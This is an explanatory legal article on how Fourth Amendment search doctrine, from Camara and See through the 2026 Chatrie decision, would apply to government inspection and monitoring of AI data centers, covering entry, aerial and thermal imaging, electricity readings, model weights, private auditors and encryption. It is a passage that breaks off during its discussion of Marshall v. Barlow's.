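# The Fourth Amendment and government inspection of AI data centers

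## What limits a government inspector at the door of a private business?

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution limits the power of government officials to search people and property and to seize things. It applies to police officers who want to search a house, a car or a phone, and also to health inspectors, fire marshals, workplace safety officers and other officials who enter a business to check that it is following regulations. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has worked out rules for these inspections in cases about apartments, warehouses, mines, junkyards and hotels. The same body of law would apply to officials who wanted to inspect the data centers where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

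### The text and its main terms

The Fourth Amendment protects people and their "houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures. It also sets conditions for warrants. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, backed by a sworn statement, and the warrant must describe with particularity where officials may search and whom or what they may seize.

Under the case law summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on a protected area to obtain information. They also conduct a search when they violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, even without physically intruding. They seize property when they meaningfully interfere with someone's possession of it.

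Officials can conduct a search even if they learn very little. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone location records that police obtained from Google, the U.S. Supreme Court majority repeated an older example in which an officer who barely opens a front door and sees only a rug has still searched the house. By the same reasoning, an inspector who walks once through a locked server hall and touches nothing has probably searched it.

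A warrant is written permission to search from a judge or magistrate, so a neutral person, rather than the official, decides whether to allow the search. In a criminal case, probable cause means a "fair probability" that the place holds evidence of a crime. The particularity requirement keeps officers from turning permission to look for one thing into a general search.

The Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. When police look for evidence of a crime, a search generally needs a warrant to be reasonable. The warrant requirement is less strict for regulatory inspectors, and the justices have disagreed about how strict it should be. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required warrants for workplace safety inspections, but three dissenters argued that such inspections should only have to be reasonable, with or without a warrant.

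### Why the Amendment covers companies

History gives little support to the view that the Fourth Amendment applies only to criminal investigations, under which a safety inspector would face no constitutional limit. Some early courts held that view, according to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, an annotated guide to the constitutional text. But during the debate over ratifying the Constitution, the Virginia delegate Patrick Henry demanded a bill of rights partly because of excisemen, the officers who collected taxes on goods. Without one, he warned, they could enter people's cellars and "search and ransack, and measure, every thing you eat, drink, and wear." The Institute for Justice (2025), a law firm that litigates against warrantless inspections, uses the passage to defend the privacy of homes, so Henry's warning is only indirect evidence about businesses.

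In 1959, the Supreme Court held that a home safety inspection touched at most the edge of what the Constitution protects. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, pointing out that much of the conduct that led to the Fourth Amendment had been searches for violations of shipping regulations. vLex's *Administrative Search (Update)* describes Douglas as "eventually vindicated, at least in part." In 1967, the Court required warrants for building code inspections when the occupant objects, in *Camara v. Municipal Court* for homes and in *See v. City of Seattle*, which involved a warehouse, for commercial premises. The *Camara* majority reasoned that it would be odd to protect people fully "only when the individual is suspected of criminal behavior."

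The Fourth Amendment protects businesses less than homes. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, the Supreme Court held that a commercial owner's expectation of privacy "differs significantly from the sanctity accorded an individual's home," and that the government therefore has more latitude to inspect commercial property without a warrant.

### Criminal and administrative searches

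In an administrative search, officials check compliance with a regulatory scheme rather than mainly look for evidence of a crime. Whether a search is administrative affects what officials must show a judge. In May 2025, a federal court in Texas refused to issue an administrative warrant for an immigration raid on a workplace. The court reasoned that such a raid requires at least the showing needed for a criminal search warrant, as Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant for Worksite Immigration Enforcement* explains.

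The two kinds of search can overlap. In *New York v. Burger* (1987) the Court upheld warrantless inspections of vehicle dismantlers even though inspectors might well come across evidence of car theft. A visit can also change character partway through, and *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), a case about the aftermath of a fire, sets out the stages:

1. Firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant or consent, and while there they may seize evidence of the cause that is in plain view.
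2. Investigators who come back later to find the cause need an administrative warrant.
3. If they find probable cause to believe that someone set the fire, and want further access to gather evidence for a prosecution, they need a criminal search warrant.

The line between the first two stages depends on the facts. In *Tyler*, the investigators had left because darkness, steam and smoke made work impossible, and the Court let them return at daylight without a warrant. The Court later refused to allow the same for a search of a private home that began at 1:30 in the afternoon, when the fire had been out since 7 that morning.

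No court has applied this sequence to a data center. If one did, an inspector checking a limit on AI training who found records that looked criminally falsified could face the same change of rules as the fire investigator who finds signs of arson.

### The lawful routes into a business

An inspector can walk into a shop or a lobby like any other visitor. For the non-public parts of a business the government typically needs a warrant, as the Institute for Justice's *Project on the 4th Amendment* puts the general rule, and nearly all of a data center is non-public. The lawful routes into those parts are these:

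- Consent: someone with authority over the premises agrees to let the inspector in, which the Court in *Barlow's* expected most businesses to do.
- Administrative warrant: a judge orders that the inspection may go ahead, on a lesser showing than a criminal search warrant needs.
- The closely regulated exception: a statute may authorize some warrantless inspections of a closely regulated industry, meaning a trade whose owners have so reduced an expectation of privacy that such inspections are lawful.
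- Emergency: officials may enter at once to deal with an urgent danger such as a fire.

The Supreme Court has recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it declined to add hotels. Lower courts have applied the label to other industries, and the Institute for Justice's *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* argues that they ignore the Court's insistence that the category is an exception. The Institute is an advocate in this dispute, but the Court also warned in *Patel* against letting a narrow exception "swallow the rule."

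An agency may be able to get documents without entering the business by issuing an administrative subpoena, a written order to produce records or testimony. The recipient can contest the subpoena before complying. A federal statute, the Stored Communications Act, may also cover data that a cloud company stores for its customers. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government needs anything from a subpoena to a warrant under the Act, depending on the category of information it wants.

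### What an inspector would find in an AI data center

A large AI data center is an industrial building with controlled entrances and a heavy electricity supply. It holds rows of racks, the metal cabinets that contain the computers. Advanced AI models run on specialized chips called AI accelerators, and one data center can house tens of thousands of them, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Network equipment links the chips so that many can work on one job, and power and cooling equipment keeps them running.

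An inspector could count the chips, note their type and see how the cables connect them, but could not tell from this what the chips were computing. To find out, the inspector would need the logs, which are the machine records of who used which hardware and for how long, or the software and data themselves. The most valuable data are usually the model weights. These are numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, so copying them is, for most purposes, the same as copying the model.

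Three groups have interests in that building. The operator is the company that runs the data center. A tenant is a company, often an AI developer, that rents space or computing power there. End users are the people and firms who use the tenant's products, and their prompts, files and chat histories may sit on the same machines. Sometimes the operator and the developer are the same company or close partners. Heim and colleagues cite Meta as a company that provides computing power mainly to itself, and OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft as a partnership.

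The operator of a shared facility does not necessarily know what its tenants are doing. It has billing information and basic technical data about how they use the hardware. Heim and colleagues judge that an operator could probably use this information to tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model and to estimate how much computing each used. They found that the operator could not verify what data went into training, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without direct access to the tenant's code and data.

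Encryption can prevent a data center operator from showing an inspector a customer's work, even if the operator opens the whole building. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer "confidential computing," which processes data inside isolated hardware that the cloud company cannot see into.

Storing something on another company's machines also does not always end the owner's constitutional protection. Under the third-party doctrine, a person generally has no Fourth Amendment claim over information voluntarily given to someone else. The majority in *Chatrie* refused to apply that doctrine to location records on Google's servers, and likened them to the emails, documents and photographs that users reasonably regard as their own. That case concerned an individual with a phone, and the Court was not asked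 whether an AI company can make the same claim for model weights in a rented rack.

### Why anyone would want to inspect one

Several governments have tied legal duties to the amount of computing, or compute, used to train a model. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives the two best-known thresholds of that time. The European Union's AI Act set one at 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some laws use such figures to define a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, and some add a revenue test.

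Nobody can tell from outside a building whether a training run has reached a total like 10^26 operations. Total training compute is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each one performs per second, multiplied by the number of seconds they run. If 20,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, they perform 8 × 10^18 per second together and reach 10^26 after about 145 days. A visitor can count the chips, but has to rely on the operator's or tenant's records for their speed and running time. A company that wanted to hide a training run could leave it out of a report or split it between buildings.

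The early rules relied heavily on companies' self-reports. Heim and colleagues objected that these may be unreliable, since companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. They added that neither the American order nor the EU law, then still a proposal, had developed practical means of verification, such as robust random spot checks. A treaty would face the same difficulty between states that trust each other less. Bernabei and colleagues describe proposals for an international body to track AI chips and verify that companies use them as declared. It would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material.

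They also recognize the privacy problem, and ask who the verifiers would be and how they would secure what they collect. They suggest that monitoring devices on the chips record only a little critical information, such as whether a training run passes a threshold or snapshots of the model weights, and not the training data. The threshold check is modest, but a snapshot of the weights is less clearly limited because it may amount to a copy of the developer's main product.

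### The two open questions

If a US official wants to enter an AI data center and the companies inside object, two main legal questions remain open. The first is whether frontier AI or cloud computing is, or could become, a closely regulated industry, whose premises inspectors may enter without a warrant. The second is what a warrant application would have to show if neither is.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either. Judges have only begun to address simpler questions about AI and privacy. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their own chatbot histories. Investigators had already sought such records in criminal cases. In September 2025, federal authorities obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user whom they knew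 only by an online username and by prompts the user had described to an undercover agent. Such a warrant seeks evidence of a particular crime, so it settles little about routine inspections.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examine how the First and Fourteenth Amendments and administrative law constrain proposals to license AI models or classify AI research. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, examines the administrative search doctrine as it relates to regulators' demands for data from companies such as Uber and Airbnb. Lu comes closest to AI data centers, arguing that the government may require cloud companies to report how much compute a customer uses, but that forcing them to open encrypted customer data may be an unconstitutional search. Lu wrote before *Chatrie* and focuses more on monitoring through cloud companies than on on-site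 inspection.

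## Which ways of checking a data center count as a search, and whose rights do they touch?

Officials can learn about what a data center is doing without going inside. Satellite and aerial photographs show the buildings and the equipment around them, thermal cameras show the heat they give off, and electricity readings show how hard the machines are working. If a method does not count as a search, an agency can generally use it without getting a warrant or giving a judge any reason. Courts have ruled on these methods at a chemical plant and at private homes but not at data centers, so it is debatable how far those rulings apply.

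### The two tests for a search

Physical intrusion is the older of the two tests for a search. The Supreme Court added the second, a reasonable expectation of privacy, in *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case in which investigators had recorded a suspect's telephone calls. Under this test, the person must actually expect privacy, and society must accept that expectation as reasonable.

The older trespass test still applies alongside the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test, and meeting either one is enough to make an action a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car. Five justices found a search because the police had trespassed on the car. An overlapping group of five found one because long-term tracking violates a reasonable expectation of privacy.

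Justice Neil Gorsuch would abandon the *Katz* privacy test. In a separate opinion in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court's 2026 case on Google location records, he wrote that judges have no sound way to decide which expectations of privacy are reasonable. He would instead ask whether officials looked through a person's "papers" or "effects," a word that once meant almost any personal property, to find something. The five justices in the majority kept *Katz*, though they agreed that property law often helps show which expectations are reasonable. The disagreement matters to AI companies because a developer's complaint about an inspection will usually concern valuable property rather than private life.

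### Photographs from the air and from orbit

In early 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected two power plants inside Dow Chemical's 2,000-acre complex in Midland, Michigan, with Dow's consent. Dow refused a second inspection. Instead of applying for a warrant, the EPA hired a commercial photographer, who flew over the complex at 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet with a precision mapping camera. The Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) that this aerial photography was not a search.

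The majority thought that the open areas of an industrial plant were more like an open field than the yard of a house. The aircraft was in public airspace, and anyone with an airplane and an aerial camera could have taken the same pictures. Enlargements showed wires half an inch thick, and trade secret law might have stopped a competitor from taking the pictures, but neither fact changed the majority's conclusion. The Supreme Court added that the EPA did not need explicit permission from Congress to use methods of observation open to the public.

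An agency could photograph a data center's outdoor cooling units, transformers and backup generators, use them to estimate how much power the site can draw, and then work out very roughly how many chips that power could run. Under *Dow Chemical*, the operator would have little ground to object.

The majority accepted that officials might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment that the public cannot generally get, such as satellite technology. Companies now sell detailed satellite pictures to ordinary customers, so satellite technology is no longer a good example, but images from a classified satellite with much finer resolution would be a harder case. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, objected to making Fourth Amendment protection depend on the manner of surveillance, because the protection would then weaken as technology advanced.

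The other limit is on constant surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fourth Circuit held in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* that police needed a warrant to record a huge area of Baltimore from the air for 12 hours a day. The court was worried that the recordings revealed people's associations and activities. Daily pictures of a warehouse roof reveal much less about either, so the decision probably doesn't help a data center operator much.

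### Heat and electricity

Federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon, and aimed a thermal imager at it from the street. The image showed that the garage roof and one wall were warmer than the rest of the home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search. According to the official summary of the holding, reprinted in Pepperdine's *Constitutional Law Cases*, officials conduct a search when they use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a private home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in.

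Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a thermal image of a data center gives a rough idea of how busy it is. A court could go either way on whether taking that image is a search. The *Kyllo* rule covers homes, and a factory's outdoor areas get little protection. But in *Dow Chemical* the Supreme Court recognized that a company has a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings, and warned that a device for hearing confidential talk through the walls would raise "far more serious questions." The agency has the better argument if its camera records heat that a cooling tower releases into the open air, but a weaker one if the camera can pick out hot and cold rows of racks behind a wall.

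Electricity readings reveal more than heat does, and the more often they are taken, the more they reveal. Suppose a data center has 20,000 chips, each drawing 1.5 kilowatts when busy, including its share of the cooling, and almost nothing when idle. At full load the site draws 30 megawatts, or 21,600 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. If the monthly bill shows 10,800 megawatt-hours, half of the chips may have run all month, or all of them may have run for half the month. Readings taken every 15 minutes, 2,880 over the month, would show which of these happened. Neither the bill nor the readings would show what the chips computed.

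The leading decision on such meters concerns homes. Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electric utility and installed meters that recorded each household's electricity use every 15 minutes. Residents could not opt out, and the city kept the data for up to three years. The Seventh Circuit treated the collection as a search in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) because the readings could reveal when people slept, ate and went out. It still found the search reasonable without a warrant because utility staff rather than police collected the data, nobody entered a home, the meters had large benefits for the grid, and the city had promised not to give the data to police without a warrant or court order. The court warned that shorter intervals or easier police access could change the result.

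Law professor Orin Kerr pointed out another limit in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* (2018). He read the decision to mean that recording a home's energy use every 15 minutes is a search at least until smart meters come into general public use.

A company can expect less privacy on its premises than a family can at home, so frequent readings from a data center should be easier to defend than Naperville's readings from homes. But the Seventh Circuit relied on the fact that the city did not intend to prosecute anyone, and remarked that using too much electricity was not yet a crime there. An agency that read meters to enforce a limit on AI training could not defend its readings on those grounds.

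Who holds the readings also matters. In Naperville, the city collected them itself. Many data centers buy power from a private utility, and an agency that asked the utility for a data center's ordinary monthly bills could invoke the third-party doctrine.

### Going inside: chips, logs and weights

An inspector who enters a server hall to count chips conducts a search under both tests. In *Dow Chemical*, the Supreme Court said that physical entry into an enclosed area would have been a different case.

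Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so someone can object to an entry only if it affects their own rights. The police in *Chatrie* had drawn a search area that included a church and a credit union. Justice Samuel Alito noted in his dissent from the Supreme Court's decision that the defendant could not complain on the church's behalf. The operator of a data center can object to an entry into its own building. A tenant that leases a locked hall or cage there probably can too. Gorsuch pointed out that people who rent a house, or live in one as family, have Fourth Amendment rights in it without owning it. A customer that only buys computing time over the internet has no space of its own in the building, so it would have to rely on its rights in its data.

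The operator's logs of who used which machines are usually its own business papers, so the operator can object if an inspector reads them. Model weights usually belong to the developer. Opening the weights file would be a search if the developer has a protected interest in it, and copying it may also be a seizure. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), which Justice Gorsuch has cited, the Colorado Supreme Court found that police meaningfully interfered with a man's possession of his internet search history by copying it. The argument that copying is a seizure is stronger for model weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model.

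### When a private auditor acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private people, so an auditor that an AI company hires voluntarily can open every cabinet and read every log without raising a constitutional question. A legislature might therefore hope to avoid the Amendment by requiring AI companies to admit private auditors instead of government inspectors.

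The main obstacle is a rule from *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), a case about drug and alcohol tests of railroad workers. Under that rule, which Gorsuch quoted in *Chatrie*, the Amendment also covers a search by a private party that acted "as an instrument or agent of the Government." He applied the rule to Google because the police had compelled the company to go through its users' data for them.

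Lu's article on monitoring AI through cloud companies describes the different tests lower courts use to decide whether a private party is acting as the government's agent. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the private party meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits treat a private party as an agent if it performs a public function, if the government compelled it to act, or if it cooperated with the government in the search.

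Most of the recent decisions concern child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online platforms to report such material when they find it, but not to look for it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google had compared digital fingerprints of users' files with those of known illegal images. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent, because no statute compelled it to scan the files. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's short statement that it had its own business purpose for monitoring its platform.

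Unlike Google's scanning, an audit is a search compelled by the government if a statute requires an AI company to admit the auditor, specifies what the auditor must examine and requires the findings to go to an agency. The auditor's commercial motive would probably not change that. Lu cites *United States v. Ackerman*, a 2016 Tenth Circuit decision, for the point that a private party with an economic purpose can still be a government agent. The audit could still be lawful, but it would need consent, a warrant or an exception, just as an inspection by the agency itself would.

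A milder law that required companies only to report the results of audits they had chosen to commission would be harder to attack, because it would resemble the reporting duty in the Google case. Lu takes this view of a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to report certain large training runs by foreign customers when they knew of them, but not to scan for them. A law that requires an audit but lets the company choose the auditor and the scope falls somewhere in between. A court that looks for compulsion could still find it, while a court that looks at the auditor's intent might conclude that the auditor was working for the company.

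Even if the auditor is truly private, officials without a warrant may repeat what a private party has already found but may not go beyond it, and courts disagree about what counts as going beyond it. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits ruled against officials who had opened material that a company's software had flagged but no employee had viewed, while the Fifth and Sixth Circuits allowed similar reviews. An agency that receives an auditor's summary of a training run should not assume that it may then read the underlying logs without a warrant.

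### Data on someone else's machines

The third-party doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases of the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), unrelated to the Google case of the same name, the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his checks and deposit slips. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the numbers a person dials on a landline. The Court reasoned that people who voluntarily reveal something to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on. If courts applied that reasoning without limit, a tenant or user would have no Fourth Amendment claim to anything on a cloud company's servers.

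*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the reach of the 1970s cases. The Court held that police had conducted a search when they obtained seven days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. It reasoned that such records reveal a great deal about a person's life, and that phone users do not really choose to share them, because carrying a phone is indispensable in modern society. The Court called its ruling narrow and did not overrule the earlier cases.

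The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie*, decided on June 29, 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and police had no suspect. They obtained a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google had these records because its Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 meters. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users, and later the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

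Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, which four others joined, while Gorsuch agreed only with the result. The government argued that two hours of data were too little to count, and that users had chosen to turn the service on. Kagan answered that the Amendment has no grace period, and that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves turning something on. Users also treat their location records as a kind of journal, so the records are more their own than a phone company's tower records are. The majority left the question of whether the warrant was valid to the Fourth Circuit.

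Lawyers disagree about how much the Supreme Court's geofence ruling changes. The law firm ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) calls it a significant extension of *Carpenter*, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it mainly modest and incremental. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) reads the ruling most broadly, telling its members that the opinion contains a general test. The test is whether the data are sensitive, whether the user understands them as his own, and whether he meant a third party to see or use them beyond the processing that a technology company does.

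Some authority supports the other side. Alito wrote that Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments still fall within the third-party doctrine, though he doubted that this would last. William S. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records.

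A tenant can make a good argument from *Chatrie* that it has not shared its files with the operator in the ordinary sense, because it rents machines to work on them and does not want the operator to look at them. Gorsuch's reasoning fits the tenant's case even better. He treated the location records as Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit them, delete them and keep others out, and because many states treat computer data as property. According to Lu, the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google likewise leave customers in control of their data.

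The government would answer that *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concern the private lives of individuals who cannot do without a phone. It would add that model weights reveal nobody's religion or medical history, and that a rich developer could build its own data center. Lu, writing before *Chatrie*, argued that training data often include confidential health and financial information, and that using a cloud company becomes less voluntary as cloud computing spreads. The property argument avoids these objections, but no other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion.

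End users have their own claim to their prompts and files. Documents they upload to a chatbot are much like the documents and emails that Kagan's majority regarded as the user's own. A typed question is closer to a web search, which Alito and the Pennsylvania court saw as unprotected. If an inspector opens raw logs to check how a model is being used, the search could affect thousands of people who never learn of it.

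The government might also argue that customers consented to a search by accepting the terms of service. Courts are split on this. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a Microsoft customer had consented to a search of his cloud folders by accepting the company's terms. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that an email provider's right to look at messages did not end its customers' expectation of privacy in them. Lu found that none of the three large cloud companies explicitly says in its terms that it will monitor customers' content for law enforcement.

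### Encryption and bare usage figures

Lu argues that tenants strengthen their Fourth Amendment claim by encrypting their data. Courts have accepted passwords and encryption as evidence that a person actually expects privacy, which *Katz* requires. To show that the expectation is also reasonable, Lu compares an encrypted file to a locked briefcase and cites a federal court in Texas that likened encrypted files to things in an opaque container. Confidential computing, which shuts out even the cloud company, further strengthens the claim. Tenants that use these protections deliberately shut others out, unlike phone owners, whose phones create tower records without any action on their part.

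Kerr took the opposite view in 2001, arguing that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy, partly because it resembles translating a text into code or another language, which the Fourth Amendment had not historically protected. If he is right, officials who lawfully held an encrypted copy of a model's weights could decrypt it without conducting a further search.

Later writers replied that a modern encryption key, unlike a code word or a foreign language, can't be guessed or worked out from general knowledge, so it keeps people out as a lock does. Lu adds that since 2001 the Supreme Court has paid more attention to what a technology can reveal and how much people depend on it. The comparison with a lock is imperfect, because a lock keeps people from reaching a thing, while someone without the key can still copy an encrypted file but can't read it. The dispute matters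 less after *Chatrie*, where Kagan's majority regarded emails and documents on Google's servers as the user's own without asking whether the user had encrypted them. If courts treat a tenant's files the same way, the tenant will have a claim to privacy even without encryption, though encryption will support it.

Lu accepts that tenants probably have no such claim to bare usage figures, such as how much computing they bought. These figures resemble the dialed numbers in *Smith*, and several federal appeals courts have treated internet addresses the same way. The operator also already records them for its own business. *Chatrie* does not obviously change this conclusion, because a total of chip-hours reveals little about anyone's private life. The conclusion is less certain for very detailed logs, because second-by-second records of chip activity and network traffic could expose how a developer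 trains its models, which the developer never meant to share.

The table applies these rulings to data centers, which no court has yet done.

| Method | Is it a search? | Who can object? |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial or commercial satellite photographs | Probably not | Probably nobody |
| Thermal image from outside | Unsettled; less likely for heat released outdoors | Operator; perhaps a tenant with its own hall |
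| Monthly electricity bills from a private utility | Probably not | Probably nobody, apart from the utility |
| Frequent electricity readings that the government collects itself | Perhaps, but possibly reasonable without a warrant | The company whose use the meter records |
| Entry to count chips | Yes | Operator; a tenant that leases its own space |
| Reading the operator's usage logs on site | Yes | Operator; probably not the tenant |
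| Reading or copying weights or training data | Probably; copying may also be a seizure | The tenant that owns them; the operator, for entry to its premises |
| Reading end users' prompts and files | Probably for documents; unsettled for chats | The user; perhaps the developer |
| Audit by a private firm under a statute that dictates its scope and sends the findings to an agency | Probably, if officials doing the same would conduct a search | The same parties as for an official inspection |

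## What must an administrative warrant show?

If a business refuses entry, inspectors can ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They can support the request by showing that the business falls under a neutral inspection plan, which is a rule fixed in advance that selects sites by general criteria. They do not need evidence that this particular business has broken a rule. The Supreme Court developed this standard in cases about an apartment, a warehouse and an electrical and plumbing firm.

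### Frank v. Maryland: no warrant needed

The Court at first let inspectors enter without a warrant. In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), it upheld by 5–4 the conviction of a Baltimore homeowner who had refused to admit a health inspector. The city's ordinance required the inspector to have cause to suspect a nuisance, and he had seen severe structural decay and a pile of rodent feces on the property. A year later the justices split evenly over a similar conviction in Ohio, which left the conviction in place even though the Ohio ordinance required no suspicion.

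In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the *Frank* majority's reasons for not requiring a warrant. The majority had reasoned that a housing inspector looks for conditions that fall below local standards, not for evidence to convict the owner. It also thought inspections impose little on the occupant, because the ordinances limit when and how an inspector may enter. Finally, it thought a warrant would add nothing, because a city decides to inspect a whole neighborhood based on its age and condition, and a magistrate would have to either second-guess that policy or sign whatever the city asked for.

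### Camara: a warrant, but a different kind of probable cause

On November 6, 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector was making a routine annual check of an apartment building. The manager told him that a man named Camara, who leased the ground floor, was living in the rear. The inspector said the building's permit did not allow anyone to live on that floor and asked to look inside. Camara refused because the inspector had no warrant. He refused twice more that month, and the city charged him with a crime that carried up to six months in jail and a $500 fine. Before trial, he asked the California courts to stop the prosecution, but they relied on *Frank* and turned him down.

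The Supreme Court ruled for Camara 6–3 and overruled *Frank* to the extent that it had allowed such inspections without a warrant. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, agreed that a routine inspection is less hostile than a police search for evidence of a crime. But he pointed out that law-abiding people also have an interest in limiting when officials may enter their homes. He added that housing inspections were more closely tied to criminal law than *Frank* had assumed, since cities enforced their codes with criminal penalties and made it a crime to refuse an inspection.

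White also explained that, without a warrant, an occupant cannot tell whether enforcing the code requires an inspection of this home, how far the inspector may search, or whether the inspector has proper authority. A magistrate can check these things without reconsidering the city's decision to inspect the neighborhood. Without a warrant, the occupant could challenge the inspection only by refusing entry and risking a conviction, which left him subject to "the discretion of the official in the field."

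The city argued that public health and safety depended on inspections. White replied that this justified inspections, but not necessarily inspections without a warrant. To justify an exception, the city would have to show that the burden of getting warrants was likely to frustrate the purpose of the inspections, and nobody had claimed that it would.

Camara lost on the second issue. He had argued that a magistrate should issue a warrant only if the inspector had probable cause to believe that his own home violated the code. White answered that probable cause depends on what a search is for. Police looking for stolen goods want to recover particular items, so they need a reason to think the items are in a particular house, and they could not reasonably search a whole city for them. But a housing inspection program is meant to bring every building up to a minimum standard, and a city cannot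 do that by visiting only the buildings it already suspects.

The majority therefore decided whether area-wide inspections were reasonable by "balancing the need to search against the invasion which the search entails." It found them reasonable for three reasons:

- Courts and the public had accepted them for a long time.
- No other method was likely to find all the dangerous conditions in a city. Faulty wiring, for example, cannot be seen from the street, and the people who live with it may not know about it.
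- The inspections were not personal and did not aim to find evidence of crime, so they invaded privacy only to a limited extent.

Under *Camara*, a magistrate has probable cause to issue an inspection warrant if the building meets a program's reasonable standards for inspection. Those standards may depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building, or the condition of the whole area. The inspector does not need to know anything about conditions inside.

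The reasoning applies less well to a new inspection program, which would have no long history of public acceptance, or to one that examined private papers, which would invade privacy more than a check of the wiring. The Court expected the standards to vary with the program. It also said its ruling did not prevent prompt warrantless inspections in emergencies, and gave the seizure of spoiled food as an example.

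### See: the rule reaches a locked warehouse

The Court decided the companion case, *See v. Seattle* (1967), on the same day. A fire inspector had asked to enter See's locked commercial warehouse as part of a routine, citywide check. The inspector had no warrant and no probable cause to believe the warehouse violated the fire code. See refused to let him in and was convicted and given a suspended fine of $100. Seattle's code let the fire chief enter business premises as often as necessary, but allowed him into one- and two-family homes only if he had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

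Washington's highest court upheld the conviction, partly on the theory that businesses get less protection than homes. The Supreme Court reversed, again by 6–3. White accepted that officials may reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes. But he held that business owners also have a right to be free from unreasonable official entries, and that this right is at risk when an inspector alone can make and enforce the decision to enter.

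White supported this with the rules for administrative subpoenas. A subpoena for company records must be limited in scope, relevant in purpose, and specific about what the company has to produce. The company can also ask a court to review the demand before facing any penalty for refusing. White thought it would make no sense to impose these "rather minimal limitations" on a demand for papers but not on an official who enters the building.

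Under *See*, officials can compel entry to the nonpublic parts of commercial premises without the owner's consent, whether by force or by prosecuting the owner, only through a warrant procedure. The opinion left open whether licensing programs may require an inspection before a company opens a business or sells a product. Courts would judge those programs case by case, under the general requirement that searches be reasonable. The Court also noted that it had not yet considered how the Fourth Amendment applies to the full range of business inspections, including those of products and financial books.

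### Barlow's: workplace safety inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let federal inspectors enter almost any workplace "without delay and at reasonable times" and did not mention warrants. On September 11, 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) came to Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing installation business in Pocatello, Idaho. Bill Barlow, the company's president, asked whether anyone had complained about it. The inspector said no, the company had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked whether the inspector had a warrant. He did not, and Barlow refused to let him into the employees' work area.

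Three months later the government got a court order requiring Barlow to admit the inspector. Barlow refused again and sued to stop the inspections. A three-judge court ruled for him, and the Supreme Court affirmed 5–3 in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). Justice William Brennan did not take part.

White again wrote for the majority. He rejected the idea that the warrant requirement was meant only for homes, pointing out that British officials had used general warrants against merchants to enforce taxes on their goods. These warrants let officials search widely without evidence against anyone in particular and were a major grievance before the American Revolution.

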